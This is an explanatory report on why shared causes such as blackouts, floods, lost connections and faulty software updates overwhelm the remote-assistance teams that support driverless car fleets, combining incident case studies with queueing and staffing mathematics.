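The failure also affected companies whose cars had kept running. China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension also halted expansion by Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide.

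### Cruise's earlier stalls in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, had already lost contact with its cars in San Francisco. Wired reported in July 2022, from internal company messages, that nearly 60 Cruise cars were disabled over about 90 minutes on the night of 28 June after losing touch with a company server. Up to 20 of them jammed a few blocks near the city centre, some in crosswalks, and employees had to come and move them. The street was blocked for about two hours. Wired also reported that Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes in May.

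In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped together in the North Beach district and held up traffic for roughly 15 minutes. The day before, state regulators had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. The company said that phones at a music festival several miles away had overloaded the wireless network and caused the stoppage.

In both cases the cars had trouble reaching the people who could have advised them, so their need for help would not have appeared as a normal queue of requests. The festival is the more unusual cause because it had nothing to do with the road. A crowd can use up the capacity a fleet needs for its help requests even when nobody is near the cars.

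### Traffic after the 4 July fireworks

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock that followed the fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). One resident sat in traffic for two hours.

There is no public information on whether help requests surged that night. They probably increased somewhat, because drivers in a traffic jam behave unpredictably and block each other. But a remote assistance agent could have done little to help, because advice can't clear a lane full of cars or recharge a flat battery.

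Electric driverless cars also power their computers and sensors while standing still, so a long jam can drain many of them on the same night. Tow trucks must get through the same traffic to reach them. A larger team of remote agents would not have solved that problem.

At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks that weekend, and one caught fire. Those cars seem to have had the opposite fault, since they kept driving when it would have been better to stop or ask for help. A fleet requests help only when its software detects a doubtful condition, so a shared cause that the software misses may produce no surge.

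### The flood of 18 November 2026

Storms usually give more warning than blackouts. Waymo tracked the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road before heavy rain reached the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots.

Some of the remaining cars still got stuck. At about 10:20 am, one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that several Waymos had apparently stalled on the street that morning. The Machine Record lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard.

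At about the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half travelling from North Beach to Mission Bay, on the other side of downtown. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach support, which he blamed on "probably too many concurrent calls". He was guessing, but his explanation matches what passengers experienced in the December blackout.

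Frazer's trip also suggests how a smaller fleet could still overload its responders. His car must have started again after most of those stops. If it needed an agent's advice each time, that one trip produced about ten requests, and a few hundred cars in the same position could produce more requests than a full fleet does on a dry day. The requests would also be hard to answer, because it is difficult to judge the water's depth through a car's cameras. It is equally possible that the software resumed each time without help. Waymo's request counts for that morning would show which happened, but they are not public.

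Waymo paused the service from around 11 am for the rest of the day. Frazer's trip must have begun at about 8:50 am, so at least one car may have been in difficulty for up to two hours before the pause. People driving their own cars got into trouble too, and the fire department rescued two people from floodwater at about 10:35 am.

Waymo stopped the service before the next storm, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, and set no date for resuming it (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Mayor Lurie announced that the company had agreed to the pause (Local News Matters, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

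This pause was much closer to the early shutdown Philip Koopman had recommended than the December suspension was. Shutting down early depends on a forecast, however, and there was none for the substation fire.

### A software change

An update can reach every machine in a fleet within minutes, and a bad one can create a lot of work for people. The best-known example was an ordinary software failure rather than an AI failure. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed computers running its software on Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

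CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the rest. Some of those recovered after repeated restarts, but many crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. A person had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete the file, often after looking up a long recovery key because the disk was encrypted.

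CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its software on Windows machines was running again by 25 July, six days after the crash. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

The users of the crashed computers, not the computers themselves, asked for help. They called support desks, much as the passengers in Wuhan called the hotline, and the main shortage was of technicians who could get to the machines. A driverless car that would not start after a bad update would also need a technician to visit. If an update instead left the cars working but less certain about construction cones, for example, they would send many more requests, and remote agents could answer them one by one.

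There is no documented case of an update causing a surge in help requests, in a driverless fleet or in another AI service. In the nearest case, FintecDaily reported that a map fault led Apollo Go to suspend service in Wuhan in August 2024. Cars in a fleet generally share map data, so one fault could affect many of them. However, it is not publicly known whether an update introduced the fault or whether help requests increased.

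The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such surges are rare, because operators keep their request counts private and could withdraw a bad update without telling anyone. They can also try an update on a few cars first and check whether requests increase before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike did not release its faulty file in stages, but it adopted staged releases for such files afterwards.

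The following figures are the best public estimates. For the two Waymo events, they cover only the cars that witnesses or the press noticed.

| Shared cause | Number affected | Time to recover | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost contact with a server (Cruise, June 2022) | Nearly 60 cars | About two hours at the worst blockage | Working connections and employees on the street |
| Overloaded wireless network, according to Cruise (August 2023) | About ten cars | About 15 minutes | Network capacity |
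| Faulty update (CrowdStrike, July 2024) | 8.5 million computers | Six days for about 97% of CrowdStrike's software on Windows | Technicians with access to the machines |
| Probable lost connection (Apollo Go, March 2026) | Usually put at 100 or more cars; estimates run from 80 to 200 | Several hours to free passengers; four months to a partial service | Hotline agents and rescue staff |
| Traffic after fireworks (Waymo, 4 July 2026) | Dozens of cars | Hours; no exact time published | Road space, battery charge and probably tow trucks |
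| Flooding (Waymo, 18 November 2026) | At least two cars, probably several more | Service closed for the rest of the day | Passable streets and, by one passenger's account, support staff |

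## Why does a shared cause overwhelm staffing that suffices on ordinary days?

A remote assistance centre works much like a call centre, and its managers can decide how many people to put on duty by using formulas that call centres have used for decades. The formulas give the smallest team that can serve a large fleet on an ordinary day, but in their usual form they hold only when requests are independent of one another.

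### Offered load and the square-root rule

Managers start from the offered load, which is the average number of responders that requests keep busy. It equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes to answer. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars is on the road, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The 800 requests an hour take 400 minutes to answer, so the offered load is about 6.7 responders.

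Seven responders could in principle do this work, but they would have almost no slack. Requests arrive at random, and a team that is busy 95% of the time takes a long time to clear even a short queue. By the Erlang C formula, the probability that all seven responders are busy when a new request arrives is 86%. Requests that had to wait would wait a minute and a half on average.

The usual remedy is the square-root rule:

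responders = load + β × √load

The manager chooses β, a safety factor. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) explain in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* that the second term is about as large as the natural fluctuations in demand. When many independent sources each send an occasional request, the number of requests in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the mean, is therefore the square root of the mean. With a safety factor of 2, the 800 cars need 6.7 + 5.2 responders, or 12 after rounding up. Fewer than 5% of requests then have to wait, and those wait about six seconds on average.

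Because the spare staff grow only with the square root of the load, they become a smaller and smaller share of the total:

| Cars | Offered load | Responders (β = 2) | Spare responders as a share of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 6.7 | 12 | 80% |
| 8,000 | 67 | 83 | 24% |
| 80,000 | 667 | 719 | 8% |

Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues simulated the square-root rule and two alternatives at loads of up to 100. When systems of every size had the same small surplus of servers, most requests in the larger systems had to wait. A surplus proportional to the load eliminated waiting in the larger systems but left many servers idle. The square-root rule kept queues short without much idle time.

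Part of the saving comes from having one queue. Suppose ten responders each handle their own group of cars and are busy 80% of the time. A request that takes 30 seconds to answer then waits two minutes on average, because one responder can sit idle while a colleague has a queue. If the same ten people share a single queue, the average wait falls to six seconds.

### Goodall's estimate for every car in the United States

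In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) estimated that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. The estimate assumes that a vehicle needs help once every 397 hours of operation and that each request takes five minutes. About 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Operators work 12-hour shifts, and the total is twice the number needed each day, to allow for days off.

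Goodall set a strict target, based on how often airline pilots become incapacitated in flight, that fewer than one request in 10,000 should arrive when all operators are busy. The offered load, or the average number of operators needed at once, is about 5,300 by day and 3,700 by night, and meeting the target takes only about 6% more staff than that. Tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion added just 6.3% to the number of operators, so near-perfect service requires few more operators than good service if requests are independent.

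The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 397 hours, which was the average time between disengagements (when the software stopped driving or the test driver took over) for Waymo's test cars in California in 2018. Goodall used it because there were no published figures on how often cars ask for help. If each car asked for help once an hour, the number of operators needed would rise from 19,072 to about 7.2 million. Goodall's figures imply about 4,500 moving cars for each operator on shift, whereas Waymo had one agent for every 43 cars in its fleet in February 2026. Today's cars probably need attention far more often than Goodall assumed, although Waymo's agents also have other duties.

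Goodall also tested the estimate against a sudden emergency, in which an evacuation puts an extra million cars on the road at the peak hour. At night, 57% of requests would wait, for an average of eight seconds. By day, 16% would wait, for less than a second. The effects are mild because the test adds cars but leaves each car's request rate unchanged. A million extra cars that each request help once every 397 hours add only about 210 to the load.

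A shared cause raises the request rate itself. If a million cars each began sending a request once an hour, perhaps because an earthquake had blocked roads and put out traffic signals, the load would be more than 83,000, about 15 times the number of operators on the day shift. In the test, any operator in the country can also answer any request, which is the most favourable arrangement for a local emergency.

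A later paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024), comes closer to a shared cause. It considers ways a government could keep people off the roads, such as entering false road closures in digital maps. Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any given moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the country's 19,072 operators could not serve that one city. The gap would be even wider in practice, because only about 5,600 of those employed would be on shift.

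### How correlation changes the calculation

Suppose that each of *n* cars needs help at a given moment with probability *p*. On average, *np* cars need help. The variance of that number is

variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

where *r* is the correlation between any two cars. It is 0 if one car's need for help gives no information about another's, and 1 if the two always need help together. The formula adds up each car's own variance and a contribution from every pair of cars. A fleet of 800 contains nearly 320,000 pairs, so a weak link between each pair has a large total effect.

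If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help, an average of 8 will need it. The standard deviation is 2.8 if the cars are independent and 18 if the correlation between any two is 0.05. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.05 by watching two cars, because it means only that when one car needs help, the chance that the other needs it too is about 6% instead of 1%.

The effect also grows with the size of the fleet:

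| Cars | Average number needing help | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 8 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 8.9 | 178 |

In a fleet of 80, the correlation roughly doubles the standard deviation, and one or two extra responders could cover the difference. In a fleet of 8,000, it multiplies the standard deviation by 20. This may help explain why Waymo's confirmation checks worked in smaller outages but not in December 2025.

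Even the larger standard deviation is a poor guide to the size of a surge. An average of 1% and a correlation of 0.05 could come from a shared cause that is present for about nine hours a year. During those hours 71% of the cars, or about 570, need help at once. For the rest of the year slightly fewer than 1%, or about seven cars, need help at any time. A manager who staffed for the average plus two standard deviations would put 44 people on duty. That would be far too few during the nine hours, and most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the year.

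*Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general form of the square-root rule, which sets staffing at average demand plus a safety factor times the standard deviation. If requests are independent, this gives the square-root rule. If a single random factor multiplies all demand, as when bad weather makes every car request help more often, the variance includes a term that grows with the square of the mean, so the spare staff must grow in proportion to the load. Under this linear rule, a fleet twice the size needs twice as many spare responders.

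Ordinary demand often lies between these two cases. Hong and colleagues studied calls to 311, New York City's line for non-emergency requests, on 96 weekdays in 2017. The variance of the call count grew as the mean to the power of 1.21, compared with a power of 1 for independent calls. Spare staff should then grow as the load to the power of about 0.6. At a load of 100 and a safety factor of 2, that means about 32 spare people instead of 20.

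The New York data cover several months of ordinary weekdays, so the square-root rule can understaff a service even without a blackout. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) similarly concludes that uncertainty about the rate of requests typically makes the rule's staffing levels too low. The rule also failed in numerical experiments in *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023), where each request made further requests more likely.

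### A worked example of 800 cars in a power cut

Suppose that traffic signals go dark across the whole area served by the invented fleet of 800 cars and 12 responders. Each car sends four help requests per hour of driving, and each answer takes 60 seconds because the responder has to judge a busy intersection. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 3,200 requests an hour, but the 12 responders can answer only 720. The offered load would be 53, eight times its usual level, because requests have quadrupled and the time to answer each one has doubled.

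The queue does not grow for ever, because a car that stands waiting for its answer, as Waymo's cars did, sends no new requests. Each car therefore repeats a cycle. It drives for an average time *Z*, here 15 minutes, and then stands still for a time *R* until its answer arrives. If *N* cars each complete a cycle in *Z* + *R* hours, together they send *N*/(*Z* + *R*) requests an hour. Once the system has settled, this must equal *X*, the number of requests that the responders answer per hour. Rearranging the equation gives

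R = N/X − Z

With 800 cars, 720 answers an hour and a quarter of an hour of driving, *R* is 800/720 − 0.25, or 0.86 hours, so each answer takes about 52 minutes to arrive. About 620 cars (720 × 0.86) are standing still, and only 180 are moving.

The fleet would reach this state quickly. About 390 cars would be stuck 15 minutes after the signals failed, and about 540 after half an hour. All 12 responders would work without a break, and they would answer nearly as many requests per hour as the 800 they handle on an ordinary day.

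The fleet can recover while the signals are still dark only if the responders can keep up with the 3,200 requests an hour that 800 moving cars would send. At 60 seconds per answer, that takes 54 responders. The original 12 could keep up if they answered each request in 13.5 seconds, or if each car asked no more than 0.9 times per hour of driving, slightly less than on an ordinary day.

These thresholds are approximate. They are slightly cautious because cars already with a responder send no requests. But they leave no margin for chance variation, and by the square-root rule, answering as promptly as on an ordinary day would take about 68 responders.

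Smaller improvements also work in combination, because their effects multiply. If 24 responders each took 30 seconds per answer, they could handle up to 3.6 requests per car per hour. Slow answers cause much of the delay in the example. If answers had still taken 30 seconds, 12 responders would have been overloaded anyway, but the delay would have been 18 minutes instead of 52.

The example is more severe than what happened in San Francisco, where 829 cars had 1,593 stoppages in 11 hours. The example's 800 cars would reach that number in about an hour and a half. Waymo's cars must have requested help less often, received faster answers or been in difficulty for a shorter time.

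### Requests that arrive in batches

A power cut raises the rate of requests for as long as it lasts. Other shared causes could produce a single burst, for example if a faulty map update made every car stop and ask within the same minute. In *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) proved that when requests arrive in large batches, the number of spare staff must be proportional to the batch size. With fewer, a request is practically certain to wait.

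They also showed that long waits can occur in a centre where most people are idle most of the time. Suppose that batches of 100 requests arrive every five minutes on average, and that each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The offered load is 10, so in a centre with 50 responders, each person is busy only 20% of the time on average. Yet whenever a batch arrives, at least half of its requests have to wait. A manager who looked only at how busy the staff were would conclude that the centre had far too many people.

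The variance explains why the average misleads. If there are always enough responders, and the time per answer varies according to the exponential distribution that queueing models usually assume, the number of busy responders has

variance = load × (b + 1)/2

where *b* is the number of requests in each batch. For requests that arrive singly, *b* is 1 and the variance equals the load, as in the square-root rule. For a load of 10 in batches of 100, the variance is 505 and the standard deviation is 22, compared with 3 for single requests. Doubling the number of batches per hour multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4, but doubling the size of each batch doubles it.

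Daw and colleagues developed the model for batches that each consisted of one car's simulated futures, not for outages. The result also applies to outages because the calculation depends on how many requests reach the team at once and how long each takes to answer. A hundred requests from one car therefore create the same queue as one request from each of a hundred cars.

The 2025 paper states the result for any requests that arrive at nearly the same time. Daw and colleagues applied it to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City and found that hiring more people than national guidelines recommended had significant benefits. They also found that the tracing agency might have done even better by changing the pattern in which data reached its tracers.

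In the model, batches keep coming, so the long-run share of requests that wait is a useful measure. It is less useful for a fleet, because a blackout across a third of a city may happen once in several years, and an average over those years would hide it. Still, if all 800 cars asked at the same moment for a 60-second answer, 12 responders would need 67 minutes to reply to them all. Finishing within five minutes would take 160 responders, or 320 for a fleet of 1,600 cars.

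### When a shared pool helps

Operators can serve several cities from one pool of responders, as Waymo does. Suppose ten cities each have 800 cars like those in the example. Ten separate teams of 12 would have 120 people on duty at a time. According to the square-root rule, a single pool of 83 could serve the same 8,000 cars on an ordinary day. The operator can keep all 120 people in the pool or save money by reducing it to 83.

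The table gives the approximate time from request to answer under each arrangement, assuming that responders take requests in the order they arrive and that every car stands still until it has its answer.

| Condition | Ten separate teams of 12 | One pool of 120 | One pool of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Just over 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | Just over 30 seconds |
| Power cut in one city | 52 minutes in that city, normal elsewhere | About a minute in that city, normal elsewhere | About 10 minutes in all ten cities |
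| Software change that has the same effect in all ten cities | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 81 minutes |

Pooling works best against a local outage. The power cut raises the total load from 67 to about 113, which 120 people can handle. With separate teams, the affected city's 12 people would be overwhelmed while the other 108 would be idle almost half the time. The correlation formula also supports pooling here. If cars in the same city have a correlation of 0.05 and the cities are independent, the standard deviation for 8,000 cars is 57, compared with 178 if all 8,000 share that correlation.

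The smaller pool loses much of this protection. The 37 people the operator did without were unnecessary on an ordinary day, but they could have absorbed the extra requests from the outage. With 83 people, the longest delay falls from 52 minutes to about 10, but cars in the nine unaffected cities also have to wait. About 1,350 cars would be stopped across the ten cities, roughly twice as many as with separate teams. The operator could reduce the effect on other cities by changing the order in which responders take requests, but this would not add capacity.

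A real pool is also less flexible than the one in the example. Because Waymo certifies its agents by type of request, a surge of one type can occupy all the qualified agents while others are free. A large storm or regional power failure can also affect several cities at once. Goodall suggested that a worldwide network of operators would cope better with an emergency than a national one, which is true as long as demand in the rest of the world is normal.

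A software change that reaches every city removes that advantage. All ten cities need extra help at the same time, so none has idle responders to lend. The pool of 120 performs no better than ten separate teams, and the pool of 83 performs worse than either. A staged release that starts in one city limits the surge to that city, so the pool of 120 can absorb it while engineers withdraw the change.

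## What happens once responders fall behind?

The calculation for 800 cars in a power cut assumed that the number of stopped cars doesn't affect how often a moving car asks for help. On a real street, a car that stops in a lane to wait for an answer makes driving harder for everyone behind it, including other cars from the same fleet. Slow answers can therefore lead to more requests. Answers may also get worse if responders hurry to catch up.

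### How waiting cars create more requests

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a dark traffic signal and sent a request to confirm whether it should cross, but no responder is free. Drivers behind it pull out to get past. Fortune described cars swerving around Waymos that had halted in the middle of intersections. The next driverless car to arrive has to interpret the stopped car and the drivers cutting across its path, as well as the dark signal. It is more likely to need help than the first car was, and a responder will need longer to judge the scene. If it also stops, the scene becomes even more confusing for the cars behind it.

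Waymo has separately acknowledged both halves of this loop. It told the California Public Utilities Commission that cars waiting for confirmation had added to congestion on 20 December. It also listed congestion and "yielding behind another stationary vehicle" among the possible reasons for that day's 1,593 stoppages. Some of those stationary vehicles were probably other Waymos.

It is unclear how strong the loop was, because traffic would have been bad that evening even without driverless cars. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told the March hearing that the streets jammed just as the city went dark, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Requests did not surge until about 5 pm, so the traffic probably disrupted the cars before they made it much worse.

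Stopped cars also make work for people outside the company, who then need its help. According to SFMTA, firefighters who find a driverless car in their way may first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the operator through the car's outside speaker and microphone. They take control of the car themselves only if the operator's representative can't move it remotely. A stopped car can therefore occupy a fire crew and one of the operator's staff at the same time.

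Callers who get no result call again. At least two of the city dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline that evening were about the same Waymo in front of the same ambulance. Someone has to answer each repeated call, even though it adds little information.

The loop is limited because waiting cars send no new requests. An operator can also break it by taking cars off the road, as Waymo began to do on a large scale at 5:55 pm. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the March hearing that the company's protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service. This protects passengers, who might otherwise have to get out on a dark street far from home, but it also keeps cars in traffic, where each may stop and send another request.

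### Sorting requests and freeing blocked cars

Delays also depend on how a company manages its queue, which includes assessing requests, deciding which are urgent, assigning them to responders and reassigning them when necessary. Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor queue management was one cause of the December jams. He said he had observed inadequate systems for this in the driverless-car industry, and that a poor system could create "spiraling delays" beyond those that a staff shortage alone would cause.

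A car has to wait again if its request reaches a responder who isn't certified to answer it, or if the responder's advice fails to get it moving. If this happens with one answer in four in the hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, the 12 responders still give 720 answers an hour but free only 540 cars. The average time a car spends standing still rises from 52 minutes to 74, even though the company has the same number of responders working at the same speed.

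The order in which responders answer requests matters more when cars block one another. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), a drivers' group that wants regulators to limit the number of robotaxis, submitted a photograph from 20 December to the Commission. It shows at least ten Waymos in a line near Broadway and Powell Street, where there is a stop sign rather than a traffic signal. Mark Gruberg, the taxi driver who wrote the submission, had once waited many minutes in an alley behind five Waymos because the first would not turn.

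In a line of ten stopped cars, only an answer to the front car can free the others. If all ten have sent requests and responders take them in random order, they will answer four or five of the cars behind, on average, before they reach the front one. Taking requests in order of arrival usually avoids this, because the front car normally stops first and sends the first request. But if the first answer doesn't help, the front car may rejoin the queue behind the cars it is blocking. At an intersection, several lines of cars can block each other in a ring, and a responder who sees only one car's camera feeds may not notice which car has room to move.

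Waymo could test Smith's explanation against its unpublished records of requests and waiting times. If the delays were much longer than expected from the numbers of requests and available agents, poor queue management would be a likely reason.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Computer engineers have studied a related loop, called a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a common framework for these failures, using simplified examples from Facebook.

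When responders stay behind, the usual cause is repeated requests. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault slows it down, and some programs stop waiting and send their requests again. The server now receives these repeats as well as 80 new requests a second. It spends part of its time on old requests whose senders have given up, so it answers fewer of the new ones in time, and their senders repeat them too. Even after engineers repair the fault, the server may still be receiving more than 100 requests a second.

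*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for this pattern and identified 21 cases, though some reports lacked the detail needed to confirm it. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% had more than one trigger, such as a software fault that coincided with a jump in demand. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted more than three days. Because companies tend to write public reports only about serious incidents, these cases reveal little about how often mild metastable failures occur.

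Repairing the trigger is not enough to end a metastable failure. In over 55% of the cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by refusing some requests. They also added capacity in several cases, or changed the rules that produced the extra work.

A loop can also reduce a system's capacity instead of adding to its load. Huang and colleagues describe a case at Twitter in which engineers tested a service at peak load on a busy day. Longer queues used more memory, so the computers spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the queued jobs. The success rate stopped falling only after the engineers removed enough load.

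Huang and colleagues proved that a system will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

safe load = normal capacity / (a × b)

where *a* is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load and *b* is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If each program may repeat a request no more than twice, the load can at most triple, so *a* is 3. If the loop doesn't affect capacity, *b* is 1, and the system is safe as long as it normally uses less than a third of its capacity. One database in the study normally ran at 10% to 30% of capacity, and it recovered by itself from a severe overload.

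Most operators don't leave that much capacity idle, because it is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache, a faster store that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. The system then depends on the cache, because if the cache failed, the database would receive ten times as many requests as it can answer. A small remote assistance team depends in the same way on the cars handling nearly everything themselves.

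A system above the safe load does not always fail, because a short trigger may end before the loop builds up. This could be another reason Waymo's confirmation checks caused no lasting trouble in small outages.

The engineer Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the problem was, since it was already well known in health care, operations research and the study of control systems. That is a reason to expect similar loops in services that people provide.

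### Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes how an overload can continue after engineers repair the original fault. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in an automated system removed all the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, so programs that needed the database could no longer connect to it. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 the next morning.

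By then a second problem had developed. AWS uses another system to manage the physical servers it rents out. This system checks each server every few minutes to renew what AWS calls a lease, and it can't start new work for customers on a server without one. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the outage began.

When the database came back, the management system tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS called this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted some of the machines, which emptied their queues. The system had renewed every lease by 5:28 am.

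The backlog then moved to other systems. The system that distributed network settings to newly started servers fell behind and did not catch up until 10:36 am. Some new servers failed health checks because their settings had not arrived, and an automatic safeguard took working equipment out of service, which left less capacity for customers. Engineers switched off part of the safeguard at 9:36 am. Customers could start new servers normally again at 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after engineers had restored the database.

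For almost three hours, until 2:40 am, the same fault also prevented customers from opening support cases, one of the normal ways to reach a person at AWS.

AWS said it would limit incoming work according to the length of the queue and test how its server management system recovers. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to its blog post. Sending hundreds of cars back at once could have caused new jams around the depots, much as the renewed leases in Virginia created a new backlog of network settings.

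### Does the comparison hold for human responders?

Human responders can also lose time to requests that no longer need an answer. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies. If the system did not withdraw those requests from the queue, agents would spend much of a surge looking at cars that had already driven on. Telephone calls are harder to withdraw automatically, so a dispatcher who has been on hold for 50 minutes may be calling about a car that has since left.

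The loop can also reduce responders' capacity, as it did with Twitter's computers. Each responder handles fewer cars per hour if jammed intersections take longer to judge than clear ones. Long shifts without a break could have the same effect.

Other parts of the comparison fit less well. Programs can repeat their requests without limit, but a waiting car adds more requests to the queue only if its software repeats the request or its passengers call for help. Engineers can also empty a computer's queue by restarting it, while deleting a car's request leaves the car in the road.

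An overload could still outlast a power cut. Suppose power has just returned in the invented city with 800 cars and 12 responders, but hundreds of cars are still stopped in the streets. Suppose the jams also double the ordinary request rate to two per hour of driving and the time per answer to 60 seconds. Answering all the requests would keep 27 responders busy. With 12, each answer would take about 37 minutes to arrive, and about 440 cars would be stopped at any time. If those cars were enough to keep the streets jammed, the overload would continue even with every traffic signal working.

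Huang and colleagues' formula gives the same result. The jam doubles the number of requests per car and halves the number of cars each responder can help, so *a* and *b* are both 2. Twelve responders are safe only if the normal load is at most 3, or 360 cars. The operator could end the overload by parking at least 440 of the 800 cars until the streets cleared, or by finding 15 more responders.

Larger fleets that follow the square-root rule have less protection, because their spare staff are a smaller share of the load. A mild feedback loop that a small operator would hardly notice could keep a very large one overloaded.

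The events of 20 December don't meet the definition of a metastable failure, because the outage that triggered the overload outlasted it. Much of the city was still dark when requests surged, and some areas had no power the next day. The late peak in public reports of stopped cars is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop either, because an ordinary backlog also takes time to clear.

Operators could estimate their risk before the next outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and programs that imitate a real service to predict which conditions make a computer system vulnerable. A fleet operator would also have to model traffic and measure how much one stopped car increases requests from others nearby.

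### What floods of alarms do to people

Too many requests can make people's decisions worse as well as slower. Control room operators at refineries and power stations have long had this problem with alarms. A single fault can set off many alarms because the parts of a plant depend on one another.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can effectively manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. It considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. IChemE based its definitions on an American industrial standard and on guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment.

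Actual rates have been far higher. The Energy Institute (2011), a British professional body, set EEMUA's recommended limits beside average figures from four groups of plants:

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Alarms active at any one time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

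The recommended daily number equals one alarm every ten minutes. At the peak rate for power stations, an operator would have less than two seconds for each alarm, which is too little time to investigate them individually. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US government's medical research agency, explains that people normally filter out information that doesn't matter to a decision. During a flood of alarms, this ability can become overloaded, and operators may miss or ignore an important one.

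A well-known example is the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control screens did not give operators the overview of the process they needed, and the control system showed one valve as open when it was shut. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

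HSE blamed the accident on inadequate maintenance and a plant change that nobody had properly assessed for safety, as well as on the alarms. In its summary of the accident, IChemE recommended limiting alarms to the number a control room operator can effectively monitor.

The threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes doesn't apply directly to remote assistance. In the invented fleet, each of the 12 responders answers about 11 requests in ten minutes on an ordinary day and is still free more than 40% of the time. During the power cut, each answers ten. An alarm can require an operator to work out what has gone wrong across a whole plant, whereas many requests from cars need only a short look and a simple reply.

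A queue also makes responders less likely to suffer the worst effect of an alarm flood, which is confusion. A control room operator sees all the alarms together and must decide which matter. An agent working from a queue handles one request at a time and doesn't need to look at the hundreds behind it. A flood of requests therefore mainly makes the cars wait longer.

The alarm findings are more relevant to the people who manage the whole event. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock, and more than 100 specialists can support them in the most serious incidents. The managers have to combine information about jammed streets, passengers, staff and calls from the city, and decide whether to suspend the service. On 20 December they had no automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so they may have lacked the kind of overview that was missing at Milford Haven.

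A person supervising several AI agents on a computer can be in a position similar to a control room operator's. Requests for approval may appear in several windows at once, with no queue to order them, and the person may start approving them without reading them carefully.

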